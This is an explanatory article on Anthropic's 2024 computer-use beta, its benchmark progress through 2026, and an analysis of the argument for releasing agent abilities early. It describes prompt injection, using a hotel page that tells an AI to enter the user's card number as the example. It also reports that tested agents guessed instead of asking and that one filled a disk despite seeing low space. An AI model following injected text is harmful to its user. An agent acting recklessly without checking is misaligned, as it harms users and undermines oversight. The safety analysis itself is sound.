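# Anthropic's 2024 release of computer use and its argument for releasing agent abilities early

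## What Anthropic released on 22 October 2024

Computer use is an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an unfinished version, running on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, to outside developers. Anthropic called the feature error-prone and warned that it could not rule out attacks. It also argued that releasing the feature while its models were weak was probably safer than adding it later to a dangerous model.

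Anthropic makes the Claude family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply. Amazon (2024), which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, described Anthropic as an AI safety and research company. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent systems, lists Anthropic as a Delaware benefit corporation. That legal form lets directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's main rival at the time was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Two days after the release, Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* noted that Anthropic had presented itself as the more safety-conscious of the two.

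### The announcement and its terms

In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller and faster model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, and computer use. Only the upgraded Sonnet supported computer use. Haiku came out on 4 November and at first accepted only text, so it could not read screenshots.

Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* presented the first, released in June, as better, faster and cheaper than Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model. The October version kept the same name and price. The software developer Simon Willison tried it on the day of release, and in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) he pointed out that developers could distinguish the two models only by the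 identifiers in their code, which ended in 20240620 for the first and 20241022 for the second. He reported that quite a few people thought the upgrade should have been numbered at least 3.6. The difference matters here because earlier Claude models could not give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, and a model needs those coordinates to click reliably in the right place.

Anthropic made the upgraded model available to all users that day but offered computer use only as a public beta, meaning that it was open to any developer but labeled unfinished and released partly to gather feedback. Anthropic had released an earlier feature, tool use, the same way in April 2024, and each feature had its own dated label. According to *Tool use (function calling)*, developers turned tool use on by adding its label to their requests, and Anthropic invited suggestions through a form.

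Developers could use the beta through Anthropic's own API (application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another), Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several companies, or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. AWS's *Announcing three new capabilities for the Claude 3.5 model family* (2024) listed it on Bedrock in a single region, Oregon, at the price of the original Sonnet. On Vertex AI, the model was generally available to customers in the United States and computer use was in beta, as the product director Nenshad Bardoliwalla wrote in *Announcing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). All three services were for software developers, and people with ordinary Claude chat accounts could not ask it to control their computers.

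Access was broad within that group. The AI Agent Index lists no identity checks on customers and no other restrictions on who could use the system. Cost was a mild deterrent. Axios reported that the newsletter author Azeem Azhar paid $4 for a 15-minute business-research task.

Developers sent Claude text and screenshots, received commands in return, and had to carry them out on a computer of their own choosing, because Anthropic did not supply one. Willison wrote that Anthropic was not hosting sandboxed virtual machines, which are simulated computers walled off from real ones. He ran the company's demonstration software on his own Mac in a container, a similar kind of enclosure. Axios cited him as its source but reported that Claude worked on a sandboxed virtual machine in the cloud. The *Model Card Addendum* that accompanied the release recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access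 to sensitive data, a restricted internet connection and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. Developers were free to ignore this advice and connect Claude to a real desktop with real accounts.

Anthropic removed the beta label on its own API on 19 August 2026, almost 22 months after the release, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. Its current documentation, *Computer use tool*, still lists the feature as in beta on Amazon Bedrock.

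### The early users

Six companies had begun trying computer use before the announcement: Asana (project management software), Canva (graphic design software), Cognition and Replit (AI products for programmers), DoorDash (delivery), and The Browser Company. Anthropic wrote that the companies were using it to carry out tasks that took dozens, and sometimes hundreds, of steps.

Anthropic described only Replit's project in any detail. Replit sells Replit Agent, an AI product that builds applications, and was using Claude's ability to work through a screen to develop a feature that evaluates those applications as they are being built. This ability suits the task because a half-built app has no ready-made functions for a testing program to call, and its buttons and forms are often what needs checking. A model that can open the app and click through it does roughly what a human tester would do.

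Anthropic gave no success rates for any of the six and used only the verb "explore", so the list is better evidence of customers' interest than of reliability. Willison's trial provides a small outside check. He first asked Claude to open his website and search it for pelicans, which worked at once. Claude also installed missing software and compiled a short program, but then failed at a Sudoku puzzle, filling several squares with invalid numbers.

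### Working through the screen instead of through purpose-built tools

Before October 2024, Claude could already act on other software through a feature called tool use. A developer writes a set of functions and describes each one to the model. When a request needs one, Claude picks a function and fills in the inputs. Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools* gives the example of turning a plain-language request to cancel a subscription into the structured command that cancels it. Claude cannot act on a program this way if nobody has written the function, or if the program has no API for the function to call.

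Computer use gets around that limit by giving Claude a tool for clicking and typing, which works with almost any program that has a window. AWS described three tools that developers could now give Claude: one for editing text files, one for issuing typed commands to the operating system, and the computer tool, which takes a screenshot and a goal and returns mouse and keyboard actions. Computer use is technically still tool use, and the requests and replies have the same form as before.

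In an example in the AWS post, its author, Danilo Poccia, sent Claude a picture of a Linux desktop and the request "Find me a hotel in Rome." Without a purpose-built hotel-search function, Claude identified the Firefox browser icon and replied with an instruction to move the mouse to specific coordinates. Poccia showed only this first step. A complete application would move the mouse, send Claude the result, and repeat the process to click the icon, enter a web address and book the hotel.

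Anthropic wrote in *Developing a computer use model*, a companion post to the announcement, that developers had until then made tools fit the model, and could now "make the model fit the tools". This is commercially appealing because a large amount of software was not designed for automation. When computer use left beta in August 2026, Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quoted a customer whose agents worked inside healthcare and insurance systems that had no API.

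This generality has drawbacks. Looking at a picture and moving a cursor is a roundabout way for one program to control another, and Axios expected AI systems to eventually skip the human interface and work "code-to-code". Something like this has happened in Anthropic's own products. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's desktop application, describes Claude using the screen when it has no connector or tool for the job. A general interface also makes the model harder to control. A purpose-built tool confines the model to actions its author foresaw, whereas a model with a mouse and keyboard can in principle do whatever the logged-in user can do, including things neither the developer nor the user intended.

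### Agents and prompt injection

A model doing the hotel search is an agent because it takes a series of actions towards a goal, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. In its current documentation, Anthropic calls this cycle the "agent loop". The model requests an action, the developer's program performs it and the result goes back to the model, without further input from the user. Government testers in the United States and Britain tested the upgraded Sonnet on tasks of this kind. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they gave the model a task and some software tools and let it run until it succeeded or used up its allotted steps.

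The loop makes mistakes harder to catch before they have consequences. A person can usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may have submitted a form by the time anyone looks.

Computer use also opens the way to prompt injection, an attack in which text or images that an agent reads contain instructions that it then follows against its user's wishes. For example, a hotel's web page might include a line telling any AI system that reads it to go to another site and enter the user's card number. Claude would see that line in the same screenshot as the room prices. Anthropic wrote in its companion post that its safety staff had identified prompt injection as a concern because Claude would be interpreting screenshots from computers connected to the internet. Prompt injection harms the user, and it needs different defences from deliberate misuse, where the user is the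 one who means harm.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic judged the release against its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The version that applied to the computer use release, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), had taken effect a week earlier, on 15 October.

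The policy sorts safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level has deployment rules, which limit misuse, and security rules, which protect the model from theft. In October 2024 every Claude model was at ASL-2. ASL-2 requires, among other things, a published account of each model, enforcement of a usage policy, training against harmful answers, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is for models with serious potential for catastrophic misuse. Its safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model from theft by attackers other than states.

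A model moves up when it crosses a capability threshold, which Anthropic specifies in advance. The 2024 policy had thresholds in two areas. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely, or to speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic listed cyberattacks for continuing assessment without a fixed threshold, and left everyday harms such as fraud and misinformation to its usage policy. Anthropic has since amended the RSP several times and, in February 2026, rewritten it, so these definitions apply only to the 2024 policy.

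### What Anthropic said in defence of the release

Anthropic gave different reasons for the early release in its two posts. In the announcement, it said it wanted feedback from developers and expected computer use to improve rapidly. It called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

Anthropic's companion post gives the safety reason for releasing computer use early. Anthropic had concluded that the upgraded model still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, and judged it "likely better" to introduce computer use at that point than to add it for the first time to a model with much more serious risks. The post cites no measurements to support this judgement about timing.

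Anthropic wrote that the upgraded Sonnet beat every publicly available model on a standard test of software engineering and was the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. Neither claim rules out stronger unreleased systems at other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI was believed to be working on similar technology and that Anthropic had gained an advantage by moving first. In Axios's view, the two rivals were coming to agree that the way to make AI safe is to release it quickly to developers and the public. The article added that both would find it harder to stay focused on safety the more AI development turned into a race.

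On the day of the release, nobody could know whether Anthropic had judged correctly. That depended on whether the risk was low, both for the people who ran the beta and for everyone else. It also depended on whether the release would teach Anthropic anything that applied to stronger models and that private testing would have missed, and whether it would push other companies to release their own agents sooner.

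## How Claude operated a computer and how often it succeeded

### The screenshot-and-action loop

A developer's program started the loop by sending Claude the user's request, the screen size and a list of commands it could use. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists all ten commands for the October 2024 tool. (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, icons and buttons on a screen.) Claude could press a key, type text, move the cursor to a point, drag to a point, click in four ways (left, right, middle and double), ask where the cursor was, or take a screenshot.

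Claude specified each point on the screen by its distance in pixels from the left edge and from the top. Only the move and drag commands took coordinates, so an ordinary click needed two commands, such as a move to (100, 150) and then a left click. The developer's program carried out each command and returned the result to Claude. Willison found that Anthropic's demonstration software used a Linux utility called xdotool to move and click the mouse. Anthropic instructed Claude to consult a screenshot before aiming at anything, to click the middle of a button rather than its edge, and to take another screenshot if a program was slow to open. It also advised developers not to send images larger than about 1,280 by 800 pixels, because of problems with resizing. A point on a shrunken image has different coordinates on the real screen.

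Claude saw the screen only as a picture, without the web page's underlying code. Hu and colleagues wrote the choice made at step t as a function of everything Claude had seen so far, which in simplified form is:

action(t) = f(instruction, I(t), I(1), …, I(t−1))

Here f is the model, I(t) is the current screenshot and the other terms are earlier screenshots. The earlier screenshots help Claude tell whether a click changed anything, but they make each request longer. If the developer's program never removes them, a task with 15 screenshots sends 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 images, and a task with 50 sends 1,275. Hu and colleagues noticed that Claude took a new screenshot only when it reasoned that it needed one, which kept the cost down.

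In an appendix to the model card addendum, Anthropic showed the loop in a data entry task. The user had three browser tabs open: a spreadsheet of vendors, a vendor request form and a vendor search portal. Claude had to fill out the form for one company at a time, look up anything missing from the spreadsheet, submit the form, check that it had gone through and start on the next company. Claude first opened the form to see what information it needed. It saw that the spreadsheet had no email addresses, so it searched the portal for the first vendor. The search result contained all the missing details, and Claude returned to the form and filled it out one field at a time.

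Claude had no script for this form and had to work out the order of the steps from screenshots. The process was also slow, because each field took three of the 2024 commands (move, click and type). A form with ten fields therefore needed about thirty commands, not counting screenshots, though pressing the Tab key between fields would save some of them.

In the appendix's one other example, a user on a work trip to Buenos Aires asked for a coffee shop within three miles with a rating of at least 4.5. According to Anthropic's captions, Claude marked cafés rated above 4.3 as favourites, "as instructed". Either Claude or the person who wrote the caption got the number wrong.

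### How Anthropic trained it

Computer use grew out of Anthropic's earlier work on tool use and on models that interpret images. In its companion post to the announcement, Anthropic singled out accurate pixel counting as a critical new skill. Language models often make mistakes in simple counting, such as counting the A's in "banana".

Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no internet access during training. The company's researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude generalised from these to other software. They reported that Claude also corrected itself and retried when it ran into obstacles. Reaching the first breakthrough took a lot of trial and error, but progress was quick after that.

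If this result is right, it suggests that most of what Claude needed was already in the model. Anthropic did not publish the number of training examples, the training method, or a score for the same model before this training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from training on the calculator and the text editor and how much came from Claude's general skill with images and plans.

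### The 2024 test results

Anthropic measured the new ability on OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks that XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, had released in April 2024. In each task, the model gets a simulated Linux computer and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When the model stops, a script checks only whether the computer is in the right final state, with no credit for partial progress. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, found that most tasks take fewer than ten clicks or keystrokes. It also found that about 8% are impossible by design, and the correct response to those is to say that they can't be done.

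Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks within the standard limit of 15 steps. The next-best system that worked from screenshots alone scored 7.7%. That comparison excludes models that also received a text description of the screen, which OSWorld allows. The best model of any kind in the original OSWorld paper scored 12.24%, according to the tracking site Steel.dev, so Claude's lead over the whole field was smaller than the doubling Anthropic reported. People scored 72.36%.

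Anthropic then raised the limit to 50 steps and improved the prompt, and the score rose to 22%. Because it changed both at once, the results don't show how much the extra steps contributed. The full results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Anthropic did not give the number of tasks in each category, but its percentages all fit the counts shown here.

| Category | Tasks | 15 steps | 50 steps, improved prompt | Humans |
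|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 54.2% (34.3–74.1) | 41.7% (22.0–61.4) | 75.00% |
| Office software | 117 | 7.7% (2.9–12.5) | 17.9% (11.0–24.8) | 71.79% |
| Daily use (browser, email, video) | 78 | 16.7% (8.4–25.0) | 24.4% (14.9–33.9) | 70.51% |
| Professional (code and image editors) | 49 | 24.5% (12.5–36.5) | 40.8% (27.0–54.6) | 73.47% |
| Workflows across several programs | 101 | 7.9% (2.6–13.2) | 10.9% (4.9–17.0) | 73.27% |
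| All | 369 | 14.9% (11.3–18.5) | 22% (17.8–26.2) | 72.36% |

Claude completed 13 of 24 operating-system tasks in the first run and 10 of 24 in the second, when it had more steps. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, and the intervals for the two scores share about two-thirds of their width. The overall rise, from 55 tasks to 81, is much less likely to be chance.

The workflow row is the most relevant to the uses Anthropic was advertising. Its tasks require moving information between programs, much as the vendor form required moving it between tabs. Claude finished 8 of the 101 tasks, and only 11 when allowed more than three times as many steps. These results suggest that its success with the vendor form was not typical.

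### Announced limits and early experience

Anthropic called computer use slow and said Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. The command list printed by Hu and colleagues had no command for scrolling or zooming, which partly explains the trouble. It did have one for dragging, but Anthropic wrote in its companion post that Claude could not yet attempt dragging.

Claude could also miss a notification that appeared and vanished between screenshots, because it saw the screen as a "flipbook" of still pictures rather than as video.

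Anthropic also described two mishaps from recording its own demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In the other, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic found both amusing, and little was at stake, but the lost recording shows that a single misplaced click can do damage that a later correction can't undo.

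Reports from early users were few and mixed. Besides the successes and the failed Sudoku described earlier, Willison had Claude run count queries against his blog's database, and that worked. Axios reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, compared the experience to delegating a task instead of managing one. Hu and colleagues tried tasks in web search, office work and entertainment, and called Claude's ability to turn a request into desktop actions unprecedented. They picked the tasks by hand as case studies, so their results can't show how often Claude succeeds. Azeem Azhar paid $4 for a 15-minute research task, or $16 an hour, for work that might well have to be redone.

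### How quickly the scores rose

Anthropic predicted in October 2024 that computer use would rapidly become faster, more reliable and more useful. OSWorld provides the longest record for testing this prediction, but the benchmark changed in July 2025, when its makers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025).

The table below lists Claude's scores. XLANG Lab ran two of the tests itself, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the later result. R&D World (2026) compiled the June 2026 figures from the developers' own documents. The late 2025 scores come from two tracking sites: Steel.dev, which took its figure from Anthropic, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*.

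| Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9%; 22% with 50 steps | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | XLANG Lab |
| Late 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | Steel.dev |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Wizwand |
| Early 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | R&D World |
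| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | R&D World |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% with 100 steps | Yutori |

Claude reached the human score of 72.36% early in 2026, less than a year and a half after the release. Sonnet 4.6 beat that score by less than one task, and Anthropic described the model only as "approaching human-level performance". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat the human score more clearly in March 2026, with 75.0%, according to SiliconSnark's *Computer-Use Agents, Explained* (2026). By the summer, Claude was more than ten points above the human score.

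OpenAI's first computer-using agent scored 38.1% in January 2025, three months after Claude scored 22%. In the corrected results that XLANG Lab published that July, the best system, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%. XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. This is slightly at odds with Anthropic's account of Claude learning from a calculator and a text editor, though a small set of programs may have been enough to get started but not to get much further.

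A score "above the human baseline" probably means less than it appears to, because XLANG Lab corrected the benchmark but kept the human figure from its original study. It had worked through about 300 reported faults. Some websites had changed their layout or begun blocking automated visitors, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers. XLANG Lab wrote that it mostly repaired the scripts and left the tasks alone, whereas Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions. Either way, such repairs tend to raise scores without any change in the model, and people would presumably do better after them too. The testers in the original study were also college students, some of them probably using unfamiliar programs.

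Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously faulty even after the update. One task was to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, and the script failed any answer that did not set both times to noon. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with commands and short programs. It saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets with code when asked to put contact details into a table. This was a sensible way to do the job, but it is weak evidence of skill with a mouse. The August 2026 result is better evidence because XLANG Lab listed Fable 5 among the systems with no separate channel for running code.

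Changes to the test software can also move scores. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for its Claude Mythos Preview model, then replaced that figure with 85.4% after revising the software that connects the model to the test, according to Steel.dev. Opus 4.7's score of 82.8% reflects a repaired zoom tool and a higher limit on how much the model could write in each turn, according to the tracking site gentic.news. A gap of five or six points between two models may therefore not reflect a difference in ability. The rise from 22% to 86% is far too large to explain this way. Anthropic's prediction was right for short tasks.

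### Longer tasks

Short tasks are a small part of what people do at a computer. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder test in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old web portal, using receipts in an email account, charges at a bank and personal details buried in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

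Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of these tasks, the best result of any model tested. Scripts check each task at about 27 points on average, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes. When XLANG Lab gave credit for each check separately, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

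The agents handled individual actions well, and clicking in the wrong place was no longer their main problem. But they forgot conditions stated at the start, overlooked messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Some also did harm. One agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and started a 372-megabyte download anyway, which filled the disk. The flipbook problem also remained. XLANG Lab included six tasks in which the screen changes between the screenshot and the action, and named constantly changing screens as an area where agents still need to improve.

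The loop had become more efficient. In the best-scoring setup, Opus 4.8 could send several commands at once, and it averaged about 480 commands per task in 103 turns. It was still expensive, at around $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task at a 20.6% success rate. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and completed 13% of tasks, or nearly $200 per completed task. Axios had expected costs to fall quickly after 2024. The price of a given amount of model output may well have fallen, but users have been using more of it for harder work.

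Newer models do better. XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August 2026, and Fable 5 completed 36.1% of the revised tasks, Opus 5 39.6% and Fable 5.1 41.7%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. These scores are not strictly comparable with the June result, but a gain this large within a few months suggests that progress on long tasks is also fast.

The latest model is Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it generates output up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 89.3% on part of a further revision of the test, OSWorld 2.1, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 14.9%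 of 2024. On the August version of the test, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit, nearly twice its rate of finished tasks.

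## The argument for releasing at low capability

Anthropic's safety argument rested on its judgment that Claude lacked the knowledge and skill to help cause a catastrophe. Claude's low scores at using a computer in October 2024 made the feature less useful, but they were not the basis for that judgment.

### What Anthropic and its chief executive said

In its companion post, Anthropic reasoned that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing cognitive skills and does little to increase them, so its main concerns were present-day harms. Later models might present catastrophic risks that require the safeguards of ASL-3 or the higher ASL-4, and computer use might make those risks worse. Anthropic could begin work on any safety problems "before the stakes are too high" by starting with a weaker model.

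Anthropic put the point more strongly to the press than in its post. Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding* quotes the company as saying it is "far better to give access to computers to today's more limited, relatively safer models". Anthropic added that it could observe problems at this lower level of capability and develop computer use and its safeguards together. The post's wording, "likely better", is easier to defend.

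Sherwood News' *Anthropic's new Claude AI can control your computer* described Anthropic as defending a release it had made before fully understanding how people could misuse it. The article also noted that the company had kept Claude off the internet during training but let it go online in the beta.

The fullest account is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that computer use "opens the aperture" through which a model applies its existing abilities, and that it was not a fundamentally new capability in the way that knowledge of weapons or real autonomy would be. But once a model has the abilities that ASL-3 and ASL-4 are meant for, he said, computer use may be what "unbounds" it. He thought it was probably better to explore the feature before then.

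Amodei also said that Claude had stayed offline during training because a model's behavior is still changing then, and he thought it a bad idea to let such a model affect the real world. He added that Anthropic had released the feature to developers before consumers partly because Claude made mistakes and nobody could safely leave it unattended for long.

### The six premises

A complete version of the argument needs six premises:

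1. Computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has.
2. Mistakes and misuse therefore cost little while the model is weak.
3. Stronger models will get the ability eventually.
4. Real use reveals problems that internal tests miss.
5. The lessons carry over to stronger models.
6. The release does not speed up dangerous developments enough to cancel the gain.

Anthropic explicitly stated the premise about existing skills. It said only that the stakes were lower than they would be later, which is a weaker claim than the premise that they were low. The stakes could still be high for a user whose email account an attacker gets into.

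Anthropic assumed that stronger models would get computer use. In its post, it compared adding the feature now with adding it first to a more dangerous model, and did not consider leaving it out. Amodei gave a reason to think that leaving it out would not work for long. He said a strong general model needs "not all that much additional training" to operate a computer, so other companies could presumably add the ability easily. However, the companion post describes much trial and error before the first breakthrough. If both accounts are right, the hard part was finding out how to do it, and competitors learn from a public release at least that it can be done.

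Anthropic only partly stated the premise about real use. It wanted to observe problems and asked developers for feedback, but it did not say why its own testers, or a small group of outsiders, could not find the same problems. It also left implicit the premise that lessons would carry over, although the plan to build up the feature and its safeguards together makes little sense without that premise.

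Neither statement mentions acceleration. In his interview, Amodei comes closest to addressing it when he expresses a general hope for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. For computer use, that would require competitors to copy the precautions as well as the feature.

The argument can fail in several ways. If computer use creates new dangers, the early period may cause serious harm. If society could keep the ability out of dangerous models, there would be no large later harm to reduce. And if nothing learned from the early problems applies later, users of the beta suffer them for no purpose.

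### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose people need some time using a computer-use model to learn how to manage it, and 100 incidents happen during that time. Each incident does 1 unit of harm if the model is weak and 20 if it is strong. If a company waits for the strong model, the incidents do 100 × 20 = 2,000 units of harm.

A company that releases early pays for 100 cheap incidents. It also pays for the later incidents that its lessons fail to prevent, and for any harm from speeding up its competitors. If p is the share of later incidents that it prevents and A is the cost of acceleration, then:

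early cost = 100 + (1 − p) × 2,000 + A

If the lessons prevent half of the later incidents, the total harm from early release is 1,100 plus A. Without acceleration, early release does less harm than waiting whenever p is above 5%. This threshold is low because an early incident does one-twentieth as much harm as a late one. If a late incident did only twice as much harm as an early one, the lessons would have to prevent more than half of the later incidents.

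Acceleration increases the share of later incidents that early release must prevent to result in fewer total incidents than waiting. If A is 500, that share must be more than 30%. If early release prevents half of later incidents, it still does better than waiting until A reaches 900. The threshold also rises if the weak model has more incidents because it is clumsier. With 400 early incidents and no acceleration, the threshold is 20%.

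The average of 20 units could also come from 99 later incidents that each cause 1 unit of harm and one disaster that causes 1,901, for the same total of 2,000. If the early lessons prevent 50 of the small incidents but not the disaster, early release leads to 100 + 1,950 = 2,050 units of harm, slightly more than waiting, even though it prevents half of the later incidents. Anthropic's reason for acting early was the catastrophic risk of later models, so the argument depends heavily on whether a company can learn anything about preventing disasters from scams and misclicks.

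### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Economists have studied a general version of this choice. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, built a model with two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first, where δ is between 0 and 1. Society finds out about the damage only by using the technology, and if it can reverse course, it stops when damage appears. The expected value of adopting fully in the first period is:

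b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected payoff from adopting in the first period. The last term is the expected benefit of continuing in the second period if the technology turns out to be harmless. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but a plus sign follows from his own expression for the payoff.) With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm. Without the value of learning, the limit would be b/d, or 33%.

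So a risk that is not worth taking for its immediate benefits can be worth taking for what society learns from it. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning. Gans's result shows that the argument requires learning to come from real use, and that this learning helps most when the decision is reversible. If society cannot undo adoption, it may learn about the harm and still have to live with it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns about the risks as time passes rather than through use, and concluded that gradual adoption is best.

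Anthropic could have ended access to the computer use beta in a day, because Claude ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. But competitors would still have known that the method worked.

Both kinds of learning probably happen. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model, where expanding a technology risks committing society to something dangerous and waiting delays its benefits. Some side effects appear only after the technology has been widely used for long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that a regulator who is unsure what a company knows or wants gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". This caps how far the company may expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A developer could apply the same idea to itself by starting small and widening access in steps.

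### A closed trial as the third option

The closest alternative to a public beta is a closed trial, in which a company gives the feature to a limited group of users it has chosen. Anthropic's comparison between now and later leaves this option out. Suppose that a closed trial has only 10 early incidents and, being smaller, teaches somewhat less:

| Option | Cost of early incidents | Later incidents prevented | Total cost |
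|---|---|---|---|
| Late release | 0 | 0% | 2,000 |
| Public beta | 100 | 50% | 1,100 plus acceleration |
| Closed trial, learning less | 10 | 40% | 1,210 |
| Closed trial, learning more | 10 | 46% | 1,090 |

All three early options beat waiting, unless acceleration is very harmful. The choice between the trial and the beta is much closer. The trial does 90 fewer units of harm at the start, which is equivalent to only 4.5 percentage points of later prevention, so it has to prevent more than 45.5% of later incidents to beat a beta that prevents 50%. But if a public beta pushes competitors to move faster and a closed trial doesn't, even a trial that prevents 40% does less total harm once acceleration adds more than 110 units.

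The central question is therefore how much a developer can learn from a small trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can test an AI system on n users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The chance that the test produces useful information is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something and α is a number below 1. When α is close to 0, a tiny test is nearly as likely to produce useful information as a large one.

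Their formula can be applied to the example by setting κ to the size of the public beta and giving the closed trial a tenth as many users. If α is 0.5, the trial has a 32% chance of producing the information and prevents about 16% of later incidents on average, for a total expected harm of about 1,694. The trial does better than the beta only if α is below about 0.04, so low that the number of users hardly affects the chance of producing the information. If κ is much smaller than the size of the beta and the trial has enough users to learn everything, the total is 1,010 and the trial is clearly better.

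Whether a closed trial can replace a public release depends on the problem being studied. Security researchers can look for attacks on an agent under a confidentiality agreement, without thousands of other users. Amodei expected the first misuse of computer use to be petty scams, as with other new technologies. Criminals do not join closed trials, so a company may need a public release to see what scammers will try. A large user base also reveals unusual websites and careless habits that a small group of expert testers would miss.

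Six companies had already tried computer use before the announcement, in something like a closed trial. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic could have continued with them, or added a few dozen more, instead of opening the feature to every developer. In its post, Anthropic does not explain what it would learn from the wider release that it would not learn from a larger trial.

The option is also practical for a company like Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to a small group of major technology companies to give them time to strengthen their defenses. Guerreiro and colleagues cite that rollout as the kind of limited test their model predicts.

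### Mowshowitz's favorable assessment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave Anthropic's argument qualified support soon after the release, calling it "a reasonable position to take" in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*. His main reason was that a sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use a computer if someone gave it permission, so people needed to prepare.

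He added a benefit that Anthropic had not mentioned. Many people, he wrote, never believe that an AI can do something until it is already doing it, and seeing Claude operate a computer might "wake up" some of them. This benefit depends on the public seeing the feature, not on Anthropic learning anything technical, so a confidential trial would not provide it.

Mowshowitz found computer use exciting and terrifying, and thought it weird that Anthropic was the first to release it. He was only mildly concerned that misuse would go beyond the usual spam and hacking, but much more worried about prompt injection.

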